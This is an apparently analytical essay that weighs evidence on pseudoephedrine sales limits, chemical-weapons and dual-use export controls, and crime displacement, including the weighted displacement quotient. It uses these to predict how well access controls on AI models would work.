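# Precursor chemical and dual-use export controls: what they prevented, what they displaced, and what this predicts for AI access controls

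## What input controls are and how displacement happens

An input control is a legal or commercial limit on obtaining something a person needs to cause harm, rather than a ban on the harm itself. Governments limit access to chemicals, machine tools and electronics, and AI developers now place comparable limits on who may use their models. The rationale is that the firms selling these inputs are fewer and easier to find than the people who intend harm. The usual objection is that a buyer turned away by one seller can go to another, move elsewhere, or learn to do without the input.

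US limits on cold medicine illustrate both prevention and displacement. The decongestant pseudoephedrine is a precursor to methamphetamine. A precursor is a chemical that someone converts into a drug, a chemical weapon agent or an explosive. In 2004 US police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and caches of chemicals or glassware. States and then the federal government restricted pharmacy sales, and by 2007 the count was about 7,000, according to *Drug Control* (2013), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The count was back above 15,000 by 2010, after makers had found ways around the limits, and has since dropped steeply again. Methamphetamine never became scarce for long. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) puts average purity near 95 percent and describes supply as high, with most of it coming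 from Mexico. The agency attributes the recent disappearance of American laboratories partly to small domestic producers being unable to match Mexican ones on quantity or quality.

The small laboratories mostly closed, but the drug remained available. This is called displacement, which means that harmful activity continues after a control by moving to another supplier, place or method. It is hard to determine how much of the activity moved and how much stopped, and the answer depends a good deal on how the control worked.

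### Cold medicine

The first US rules applied far upstream of the pharmacy, requiring importers and wholesalers from 1989 to keep records of their customers and report suspicious orders. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists the rules that followed, which appear to fix gaps in earlier ones. A 1995 rule covered products containing only ephedrine, a close relative of pseudoephedrine, but not products that combined it with another medicine. A 1996 law added the combinations. In 2001 Congress cut the most that a customer could buy at once from 24 grams to 9. The list also includes rules on what Giommoni calls essential chemicals, such as solvents and acids, which aid a reaction without ending up in the drug.

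Oklahoma extended the control to retail sales in 2004, requiring photo identification and a log of every sale, and more than 30 other states had passed retail laws by November 2005. The President signed the federal version, the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, in March 2006. DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) sets out its terms. A shop may sell one customer at most 3.6 grams a day, or about 146 30-milligram tablets. A customer may buy at most 9 grams in 30 days, of which no more than 7.5 may come by mail. The seller must keep the product behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check a government photo ID, and record the product, quantity, name, address and time in a logbook, keeping each entry for at least two years. The buyer must sign the logbook, which carries a printed warning that a false entry can bring five years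 in prison. Sellers must also certify to the Attorney General that they have trained their staff. DEA wrote the limits into its own regulations that September through an interim rule, *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006).

Nine grams is 366 tablets, or about twelve a day for a month. That is generous for anyone with a cold, but the limit had to be high because it also covers millions of people with allergies. It also allows a group of people to each buy the legal maximum and pool their tablets, which police call smurfing. Paper logbooks do little to stop even one person from buying at several shops, since pharmacists can't see each other's books.

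Electronic tracking deals with the second problem. The shop enters the sale in a shared database, which totals the customer's recent purchases and alerts the clerk to refuse a sale that would exceed the limit. The clerk can override the refusal, for example under threat of violence. By December 2012 nineteen states used such a system, and in seventeen of them the makers of cold medicine paid for it. Some states also set limits lower than the federal one. For example, the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2023) allows 7.2 grams in 30 days. These measures don't stop pooling, because every purchase in the pool is within the limit. GAO found that tracking had helped to enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of laboratories.

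Oregon and Mississippi went furthest, making pseudoephedrine a prescription drug in 2006 and 2010 respectively. This replaced a numerical limit with a doctor's judgment, since neither state capped how much a doctor could prescribe. Laboratory counts fell in both states, and GAO cautiously gave the rule some of the credit. Both states have since dropped it. Mississippi repealed it in 2021 with support from the manufacturers' trade body, CHPA (2021), which argued that the rule kept ordinary patients from a safe medicine. The Oregon Legislature replaced the rule with electronic tracking from January 1, 2022. An input control burdens every legitimate user to reach a few illegitimate ones, and here the legitimate users, or at least their suppliers, eventually won its removal.

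### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids member states to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if it is intended for a prohibited purpose. Besides banning the harm itself, the Convention controls inputs through three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A chemical's schedule depends on how dangerous it is as a weapon or precursor and how much civilian industry uses it.

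Schedule 1 holds nerve agents such as sarin and their close precursors, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, generally on a small scale. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War and plastics manufacturers still need.

Governments collect figures from their companies on production and trade in these chemicals above set thresholds, and declare them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. Transfer rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. States may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Schedule 2 chemicals may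 also go only to members. Schedule 3 chemicals may go to a non-member if its government first supplies an end-user certificate, in which it names the final users and promises that they will not make weapons with the chemical or re-export it.

That certificate is a promise by the importing country's government, so it works badly when that government can't be trusted. It also matters less than it used to, because only a few states remain outside the Convention and sales between members depend mostly on national licensing.

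The Australia Group tries to make national export licensing consistent. Governments set it up in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with Western supplies, and it now has about forty member states plus the European Union. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on a list of items, and each requires an export license for them under its own law. The list is wider than the Convention's schedules, since it includes production equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and pumps, biological agents, and some precursors that the schedules omit. Members also tell one another when they refuse a license, and agree to consult before approving essentially the same sale. This directly addresses displacement, because a refusal does little good if a competitor in another country takes the order. The arrangement does not bind suppliers in non-member countries, including China.

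### Dual-use exports and AI models

A dual-use good has both civilian uses and military or criminal ones. Examples include radars, advanced semiconductors and much of the equipment on the Australia Group's list. Export controls on such goods begin with a control list, which describes items by their technical properties. An exporter of a listed item may need a license, depending on the destination, the buyer and the use.

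GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes how the United States reviews an export license application. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, receives the application and screens the parties against its watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make an independent recommendation, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements. The bureau then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. A second instrument is the party list, such as the bureau's Entity List, which names people and organizations that the government reasonably believes to be involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or at risk of becoming so. A listed party may be unable to obtain goods that another buyer in the same country could. The third instrument is the end-use check, an inspection before or after export to verify that the foreign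 buyer is genuine and uses the goods as declared.

All three depend on knowing who the buyer is, and the usual way to hide that is transshipment, sending goods through an intermediate country on the way to their real destination. They also depend on the people who read the applications. GAO found that the part of the bureau that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the bureau reported a much larger workload from Russia, China and a transfer of firearms cases. The other departments lacked ready access to everything relevant to an application, and their officials complained that the bureau had sometimes dropped license conditions they had all agreed on. (The bureau answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard terms.)

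An AI access control limits who may use an AI model or some of its capabilities, and resembles the controls above. Like a pharmacist, a developer may ask for proof of identity before opening an account or unlocking a stronger model. It may refuse service in certain countries, as an export licensing office would. It may ban accounts that break its rules, which amounts to a private party list, and it may reserve capabilities such as advanced cybersecurity work for users it has approved in advance. These controls work only if the model runs on computers the developer controls, so that the developer can refuse each use. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run independently, can't refuse these uses after release.

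### Displacement by supplier, place and method

Giommoni writes that when a control takes effect, a drug manufacturer has few choices: leave the business, find another synthesis or a less controlled chemical, or get the same chemical by smuggling or theft. Only the first ends the activity. The last is perhaps better described as evasion, because the manufacturer still uses the same input. Pooled pharmacy purchases are also evasion, and the remedy is better enforcement. Displacement proper would continue even under perfect enforcement, because the activity has moved outside what the rule covers.

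Displacement by supplier occurred early in the history of methamphetamine. *Methamphetamine* (Franco, 2007), a background paper for Congress, reports that the black market of the early 1960s relied on pills and ampoules diverted from drug companies and doctors. Restrictions on two pharmaceutical brands in 1962 led to the first illicit laboratories, generally run by motorcycle gangs around San Francisco. These laboratories supplied users with a weaker product than the diverted pharmaceuticals.

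The United Nations concluded in its World Drug Report 2026 that methamphetamine manufacture had shifted from the United States to Mexico over the past two decades, according to a newspaper account, *ONU identifica a México como principal origen de la metanfetamina en Norteamérica* (Cortez, 2026). The pharmacy limits plausibly contributed to this shift, but they were not the only cause. Large Mexican organizations had the advantage of scale regardless of the limits, and by 2013 the DEA already credited them with supplying about 80 percent of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States.

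The same producers are also an example of displacement by method. Mexico cut its imports of pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned nearly all use of it in 2008, and producers there now make methamphetamine by a route that does not need it. In its 2023 analysis, the DEA found that more than 98 percent of the seized samples were made by that route. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, some of the replacement chemicals then came under international control, and after 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. UNODC reports that these two chemicals made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

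Total harm can fall even when much of an activity moves elsewhere. If a control stops 40 percent of the activity and the other 60 percent moves, total harm falls by 40 percent, provided the part that moved does as much harm per unit as before. If it does twice as much harm per unit, total harm rises by 20 percent.

There are decent reasons to expect some fall. A new method takes time to work well, and Giommoni expects at least a temporary disruption, during which the drug becomes scarcer and more expensive and people use less of it. The disruption should be larger where supply concentration is high, meaning that a few suppliers provide most of an input. Methamphetamine is a better target in this respect than heroin or cocaine because, as Franco points out, its ingredients come from a limited number of factories rather than from crops spread over vast territories. A control that reaches those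 factories can produce a supply shock, a sudden, large fall in the availability of a good, whereas a limit at the pharmacy counter reduces supply gradually. Harm can also fall in places or forms that the control did not target, which is called diffusion of benefits and is the opposite of displacement. For example, if a state's new rule put out of business a methamphetamine cook who also sold across the border, the neighboring state would benefit without having passed a rule of its own.

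The place of production also matters because home laboratories do harm apart from the drug itself. According to GAO, police reported that American laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Over five years, Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories, and their foster care cost about $70 million. When production moves to Mexico, Tennessee no longer bears those harms, even if consumption does not change. Some of them appear in Mexico, along with new ones. DEA describes Mexican cartels competing for control of the port of Lázaro Cárdenas, partly because precursors arrive there. An accounting of the pharmacy limits that covered only the United States would be incomplete because it would leave out the harms in Mexico.

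Adaptation can also increase the harm per unit produced. When US authorities went after the motorcycle gangs in the 1980s, underground chemists turned to a simpler process whose product, Franco writes, was significantly more potent. That crackdown targeted sellers more than an input, but the pharmacy limits had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The small-batch method that spread after 2007 suited a rationed market because it needed less pseudoephedrine, but users tended to hold the container close to their bodies and were burned from the waist to the face when it caught fire.

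## Theory of when cutting off an input reduces harm

An input control can make the input more expensive, or it can make it so scarce that producers can't fill their orders. For drugs, such a shortage can multiply the street price, but even a large increase in the price of ingredients barely changes it, because most ingredients cost very little compared with the finished product.

### When the input costs more

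Suppose an input makes up a share s of the final price, and its own price rises by a proportion r. If producers need a fixed amount of the input and pass on exactly the extra cost, the final price rises by about s × r. For example, suppose an input that makes up 2 percent of the final price becomes ten times as expensive. The increase is nine times the original price, so r is 9 and the final price rises by 0.02 × 9, or 18 percent.

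How much less people then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1 percent rise in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, an 18 percent price rise cuts consumption by about 9 percent. Buyers as a group then spend about 7 percent more, because they pay 18 percent more for 91 percent of the quantity. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) point out in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that overdoses depend on consumption, while corruption and theft by users depend on spending, so a control like this could reduce overdoses but increase theft. People also respond more to a price rise over time. One study they cite, of opium use in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945, put the elasticity at −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. At the long-run figure, the same 18 percent rise would cut consumption by about a quarter, but only if the control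 lasted long enough for people to adjust.

For most illegal drugs, 2 percent is a high estimate of s. Cocaine that sells for more than $100 a gram in Chicago costs about $1 a gram when it leaves Colombia, and the refining chemicals account for only part of that dollar. If they cost ten cents, a tenfold increase in their price would add less than 1 percent to the retail price.

"Risks and Prices", a 1986 essay by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, attributes these markups to the risks dealers take. Dealers want compensation for the risk of prison, robbery and violence, much as miners earn more than people who do similar work above ground. Enforcement therefore acts like a tax, which dealers pass on to users. Caulkins and Reuter reproduce a breakdown of cocaine's 1990 retail price in which compensation for the risk of prison makes up 24 percent and compensation for physical risk 33 percent. A courier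 company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smugglers added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

Risk adds most to a drug's price at the retail level, because a street seller spreads it over few grams. Caulkins and Reuter imagine a smuggler who wants $5 million a year and moves 500 kilograms, and a retailer who wants $50,000 and sells half a kilogram. To earn that, the smuggler has to add $10 a gram and the retailer $100. If most of the price is added near the user, a control that makes ingredients more expensive hardly changes the retail price.

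"Risks and prices" fits the pattern of markups better than it fits changes in price over time. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter as high. Their explanation is that the market was still growing and unsettled in the 1980s, and that dealers may take a long time to react to new risks. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but that there is little evidence that more arrests or seizures raise them further. If input controls follow the same pattern, the first serious restriction should have most of the effect and later tightening should add much less.

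The s × r formula also assumes that sellers pass on a cost increase as a fixed sum, which economists dispute. Suppose the import price of heroin rises from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram when the retail price is $500,000. If each seller passes on only the extra $25,000, the retail price rises by 5 percent. But some of a dealer's costs, such as theft by employees, depend on the value of the stock and not its weight. If all costs depended on value, the retail price would rise by 50 percent, to $750,000. Wholesale and retail cocaine prices did move in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, but they were mostly falling, and the growth of the industry could have lowered both. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open, and suggest that the fixed-sum version may apply higher up the supply chain, where precursors enter.

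An important exception to a small s is methamphetamine made at home and sold to acquaintances. There is almost no distribution chain, so ingredients account for much more of the price. Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimated that US precursor controls raised domestic production costs by 114 to 190 percent. According to Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, those controls could have more than doubled the price of the drug if buyers had not switched to Mexican imports. With a long international supply chain, s is small again. The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* makes this point about New Zealand, where markups along the chain are so large that even big savings in production may have little effect on the street price.

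### When the input runs short

Suppose a government closes suppliers that hold a share c of the market, and the remaining suppliers can each expand by a proportion k. The market loses c and gets back up to k(1 − c), so the shortfall is c − k(1 − c), or zero if that number is negative. With k = 0.2, closing half the market leaves a shortfall of 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Closing 5 percent leaves no shortfall, because the other suppliers could add 19 percent. A closure smaller than k/(1 + k), which is one sixth of the market when k is 0.2, only changes who makes the sales.

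A shortage of an input can reduce purchases of the final product even if the input is cheap. If the elasticity of demand stays at −0.5, the final price has to rise to about 2.8 times its old level before buyers cut their purchases to 60 percent of what they were. An input that began as 2 percent of the final price would then be worth about 90 times its old cost to anyone who still had some and could capture the whole increase. This drives displacement, because the better a control works, the more anyone can earn by finding a way around it.

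Australia's heroin shortage of 2001 shows how large such a shock can be. The price of a gram of pure heroin rose from $750 in 2000 to $2,250, and was still $1,500 in 2003. Overdoses fell by as much as 80 percent within three months. Researchers disagree about whether enforcement caused the shortage, although Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible explanation.

They describe two ways that a government might produce a shock on purpose. It can remove a large share of suppliers at once or take away a practice that all suppliers rely on. Mass arrests of street dealers almost never reach the break-even point. A US city of a million people has perhaps 3,300 cocaine sellers, and police consider it a large operation to arrest a few hundred of them, about a tenth. With k at 0.2, the other nine tenths could more than replace the lost sales. Taking away a shared practice affects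 every supplier who relies on it, however many there are. When Peru's air force began intercepting planes that carried coca paste to Colombia, every trafficker who used the route had to find another one. Precursor controls can work the same way if all producers need the same chemical.

The value of k depends on what limits the remaining suppliers. In an established drug market it is high, because a dealer with more customers can ask the wholesaler for more. Caulkins and Reuter expect it to be lower when a drug is new, since people mostly learn high-level dealing from someone who already does it, and few people do. This would favor acting early, but they admit that there is almost no direct evidence for it, partly because nobody measures markets that stay small. For a chemical with large legal uses, k depends less on factory capacity than on how much more the remaining careless or corrupt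 sellers could divert, and even a small share of a huge legal trade may be enough.

### How long it lasts and what takes its place

Shortages end when new suppliers or methods appear. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, argued that evaluations had measured the size of the initial drop in harm, although the benefit depends mostly on the total reduction over time.

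One unit here is the harm the activity did per year before the control. If a 40 percent shortfall shrinks steadily to nothing over 18 months, that area, the harm averted, is 0.4 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.3 units, roughly 16 weeks' worth. If half of the missing activity moves to a substitute 1.5 times as harmful, the substitute's harm cancels three quarters of the gain (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), leaving 0.075 units, or about four weeks' worth. If producers also switch permanently to a method that does 5 percent more harm than the old one, the extra harm cancels the remaining gain within 18 months of the market's recovery.

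The burden on lawful users doesn't shrink when criminals adapt. If it equaled 0.02 units a year, it would cancel a gain of 0.3 units in 15 years and a gain of 0.075 units in less than four. Reuter and Caulkins warned that a control can look worthwhile at first but not later. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, judged that these controls were probably cost-effective initially but that producers' long-run adjustments weakened the case for them.

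This arithmetic may understate the benefits of temporary shortages. Most people who ever use a drug start within a narrow range of ages, so a person who passes through those years during a shortage may never start. Some users enter treatment during a shortage and don't return to their old habits. Caulkins and Reuter also list four disruptions to heroin and cocaine supplies that coincided with the end of a long rise in use. They call the coincidence intriguing, but nobody knows what would have happened without the disruptions.

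### Controls that need every country

A buyer who can't get an input at home needs only one other country willing to sell it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes the general problem. The total amount of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, sometimes depends only on the smallest contribution, rather than on the sum of contributions as economists had usually assumed. The paper's example is a low island where each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so any one owner can leave the whole island exposed to flooding by building too low.

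If export controls work like this, a strict country gains nothing by becoming stricter while a lax one keeps selling. Adding members also makes failure more likely. If forty countries each have a 95 percent chance of enforcing a rule properly, and their chances are independent, the probability that all forty do so is about 13 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, the probability is only about 67 percent.

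The model gives some reason for optimism, because in weakest-link situations people who shirk can't rely on others to make up the difference, so they are less tempted to shirk. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with groups of players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As they expected, players free-rode least when the smallest contribution set the total and most when the largest one did. But that reasoning requires everyone to want the result. A country that earns money from chemical exports and doesn't suffer from the drugs or weapons made with them can still undermine the controls for everyone, and has little reason not to.

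The pure model is too pessimistic because reaching the weakest country also costs something. Buyers have to arrange smuggling, false documents or a move abroad, and that cost limits how high r can go. If the detour triples the price of the input (r = 2), tightening controls elsewhere can't raise the price of a product with s = 2 percent by more than 4 percent. A shortage also remains if the lax country can't supply enough of the input to replace what the strict countries cut off.

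### Why the more capable remain

Getting around a control usually takes money, contacts or skill that some people don't have. Suppose a front company costs $100,000 a year to run. That adds 20 cents a gram for an organization that makes 500 kilograms of a drug a year, but $200 a gram for someone who makes half a kilogram. The small producer can't absorb that cost and quits, and the organization may end up with the customers.

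So a fall in the number of offenders overstates the fall in harm. If 80 amateurs each do one unit of harm and 20 professionals each do five, the total is 180 units. A control that stops 60 of the amateurs and two of the professionals removes 62 percent of the people but only 39 percent of the harm (70 units), and the average remaining offender is more dangerous than before. In a drug market, the total can climb back toward 180 as the remaining offenders expand. This is less of a concern with weapons, because professional groups don't normally take over attacks that amateur groups abandon.

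Giommoni and colleagues describe an apparent case of this selection in the Czech Republic, which tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009. Neither arrests nor hospital admissions for intoxication fell. The researchers who studied the change suggested that the trade had shifted to more organized groups, which bought ingredients in neighboring countries with looser rules. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that, worldwide, methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024 while the number of laboratories that authorities dismantled fell by 94 percent. It attributes the fall partly to larger-scale production and relocation to countries with weaker controls, but also to a narrower definition of "laboratory", so the 94 percent figure exaggerates how much production has consolidated.

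A control that only trims profits probably weeds out fewer inefficient businesses. Caulkins and Reuter cite David Boyum's observation that drug businesses almost never lose money, so inefficient ones can survive for a long time. To force them out, a control has to cut off something they can't work without.

### Whether supply concentration is the condition for success

Concentrated supply helps input controls reduce harm, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. People who are optimistic about these controls often point to it because closing one or two large firms can push c past the break-even point. Their usual example is the closure of US ephedrine suppliers in 1995. The argument also matters for AI, since a few companies supply the most capable models.

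In the best available tally, Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and counted 14 as effective. Both interventions that closed a company diverting chemicals worked, as did five of the ten controls on wholesale trade and seven of the 25 on retail sales. There are fewer wholesalers than pharmacies, so we would expect this ranking if market concentration mattered. But the test is rough. The review didn't measure market shares, included only two closures, and counted some retail rules as effective because police found fewer laboratories, even though the drug's price didn't change.

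Opium bans show that cutting off an input can affect the market even when the input has many producers. More than two million people worked in Afghan poppy growing and harvesting in the mid-2000s, yet the Taliban's earlier ban appears to have affected prices in Europe. Turkey's ban contributed to a US heroin shortage in the early 1970s. In both cases one government had authority over a large share of the supply, which served the same purpose as having few suppliers.

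Removing suppliers from a concentrated market may do little if others can easily replace them. The cocaine and heroin trades probably have the fewest participants at the export and transit stages, but Caulkins and Reuter doubt that these stages are bottlenecks, because many competent people could step in. Within 25 years, four different regions were each the main supplier of heroin to the United States. A regulator who counted suppliers at one time would have seen a concentrated market and overestimated the effect of removing the largest one.

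If new suppliers and methods replace a share m of the original supply, the shortfall becomes c − k(1 − c) − m. With k at 0.2, closing half the market leaves a 40 percent shortfall on the first day, which disappears once m reaches 0.4. Even closing a monopoly has no lasting effect if m reaches 1. The initial shortfall therefore depends mostly on how concentrated the market is, and it lasts until these substitutes fill it.

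The durations in the review broadly agree with this. Methamphetamine controls typically had effects for between four months and two years, while a 1989 US law disrupted heroin for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues point out that methamphetamine producers can change methods and move more easily. For cocaine, the effects of the 1989 law lasted one to two years, but those of a 2006 US rule on a refining chemical lasted at least seven. That rule coincided with a doubling of the price and a fall of about a third in past-year use. Higher production costs can't explain this, because growing and refining together account for less than 1 percent of cocaine's retail price. The rule would have had to cause a severe shortage that thousands of small processors failed to get around for years. Giommoni and colleagues find this surprising enough to want independent confirmation. They propose checking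 other countries, which also get their cocaine from South America and should have seen a similar disruption if the rule was responsible.

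## How reduction is told apart from relocation

Agencies that run input controls mostly report their own activity, such as seizures, closed laboratories, denied licenses or banned accounts. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure harm, because they depend on both how much prohibited activity there is and how hard agencies look for it. Seizures can therefore move in the opposite direction from smuggling. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 shipments a year and customs officers catch 50 of them, or 5 percent. If a control cuts the traffic to 800 shipments while a bigger budget lets officers catch 10 percent, seizures rise to 80. If the traffic instead grows to 1,600 shipments and budget cuts reduce the share caught to 2.5 percent, seizures fall to 40.

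Enforcement and harm moved in opposite directions in New York City between 1993 and 2013. The misdemeanor arrest rate rose by 54.8 percent while the violent crime rate fell by about 72 percent, according to Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*. Anyone who used arrests to measure crime would have concluded that the city was getting more dangerous. (Whether the arrests helped to cause the fall is a separate dispute, in which estimates range from a large effect to none.)

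An AI developer that bans twice as many accounts may have twice as many abusers, a better detector or a stricter rule. A count of denied licenses leaves out the buyers who stopped applying. Counts of home laboratories are a slightly better measure of harm, since the laboratories are dangerous in themselves, but the counts still depend on how hard the police search.

Overdose deaths, hospital admissions, purity-adjusted prices and confirmed attacks are closer to the harm than measures of enforcement activity are. Even research on crime sometimes treats activity as an outcome. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, accepted arrest data as one measure of whether extra policing had worked, although extra police can make more arrests whether or not crime falls.

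### What a sound test needs

A sound test needs an outcome measure and an estimate of what would have happened without the control (a counterfactual). It also needs data on a place or method where displaced activity would show up, and it must cover enough time for people to adapt.

An experiment in Minneapolis shows why measuring a reduction requires a comparison group. Researchers randomly assigned half of 110 small, high-crime areas to receive two to three times the usual police patrols. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (Weisburd and Green, 1995) reports that calls about crime fell by 19 percent in those areas and by 6 percent in the others, so the extra patrols probably account for about 13 percentage points of the fall. The drop was statistically significant in thirteen areas with extra patrols, but also in seven without them, so a study that only compares an area before and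 after extra patrols could credit them with a drop they didn't cause.

Governments rarely assign national rules at random, so researchers compare a country that adopts a rule with other countries, as Giommoni and colleagues propose for the US rule on a cocaine-refining chemical. The comparison fails if displaced activity reaches the control country. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, a guide for police analysts, gives an example in which crimes fall from 100 to 75 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 110 next door, and stay at 100 in a distant area. An analyst who uses the neighboring area as the control concludes that the program prevented 35 crimes. But the steady count in the distant area suggests that crime would not have changed without the program, so the program cut 25 crimes in the treated area but moved 10 next door, for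 a net reduction of 15. A study of one US state's restrictions on cold medicine risks the same mistake if it uses a neighboring state as the control.

A rise elsewhere doesn't prove displacement either. When police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, people claimed that it had moved to another drug market. But that market was much smaller and sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Tracing the people or the product, as well as the totals, helps show whether a market has moved.

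How long an evaluation needs to run depends on how quickly people can adapt. Methamphetamine controls typically lost their effect within two years, so a six-month evaluation could record the drop and miss the recovery. A short evaluation can also underestimate a control's effect, because producers may carry on as usual until their stockpiles run out.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson, in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* (2003), introduced a single number that compares the change in the place likely to receive displaced crime with the change in the treated place. Let A be the count of crimes in the treated area, B the count in the area likely to receive displacement, and C the count in a control area, with 0 for the period before the program and 1 for the period during or after it. The weighted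 displacement quotient is

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0).

Dividing by C removes the general trend. Suppose A falls from 100 to 60, B rises from 50 to 70, and C stays at 200. The top of the fraction is 70/200 − 50/200, or 0.10, and the bottom is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.20. The quotient is −0.5, so displacement to B offset half the gain in A. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement canceled the whole gain, and anything below −1 would mean that the program did more harm than good. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, and a quotient above 1 means that the spillover is larger than the direct effect.

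The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a formula for the total net effect, the number of crimes prevented across both areas: [A0(C1/C0) − A1] + [B0(C1/C0) − B1]. Here the total net effect is 40 − 20, or 20 crimes.

Both results depend heavily on the control, C. Suppose A and B change as before, but C falls from 200 to 160 because crime is falling everywhere. Without the program, A would have fallen to 80 and B to 40. The program therefore prevented 20 crimes in A and added 30 in B, which makes the quotient −1.5 and the net effect 10 extra crimes.

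The quotient is meaningful only if crime fell in A relative to the control. If crime rises in A and falls in B relative to the control, the quotient is also negative, although nothing moved from A to B. If A barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and the quotient can be huge even when B changed only slightly.

Small counts also make it hard to tell reduction from relocation. If the crimes in the first example are independent events, the net gain of 20 has a standard error of about 22, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 24 extra crimes to 64 prevented. With counts ten times as large, the net gain would be 200 and the standard error about 71, which is much clearer evidence of a real reduction.

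The analyst also has to choose the buffer area, B. In *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), Ratcliffe and Breen applied the weighted displacement quotient to police patrols in Camden, New Jersey. They found a marked fall in crime in the target area and signs of a further benefit around it. They warn against drawing a buffer of fixed width, because offenders may not cross a river, a busy road or a gang boundary, in which case crimes on the far side were not displaced from the target area.

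A large B also makes displacement hard to detect. At one of the Minneapolis sites, a change of 49 calls was statistically significant, but the surrounding two blocks had 1,116 calls in a year. If all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by only 4 percent, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Displacement and diffusion can also cancel each other out. Weisburd and Green worry that studies like theirs are biased toward finding no displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the direct effect.

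### What reviews of crime prevention found

In the best-known review, *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) collected 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks. The evaluations contained more than 570 separate examinations of side effects, of which 26 percent found displacement and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to estimate the overall result, displacement was on average smaller than the direct gain. This is good evidence against the old assumption that crime always moves elsewhere.

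The overall percentages hide a difference that matters for input controls:

| What might change | Examinations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in examinations of place. In the other 300 examinations combined, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. Only 49 examinations covered displacement by method, a central worry with precursors. The percentages are also rough, because the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* advises using the percentages as a general guide.

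Later reviews of policing are more favorable, but they mostly examine displacement from one place to another. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the benefits of policing were more likely to spread to surrounding areas than crime was to move there. The 2019 review by Braga and colleagues covered 78 tests of policing at crime hot spots, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomized studies, and the benefits tended to spread to the surrounding area. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) also found that diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement, as did the 2024 review of disorder policing by Braga and colleagues, which covered 59 tests. In the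 2024 review, however, aggressive enforcement against minor offenses did not significantly reduce crime.

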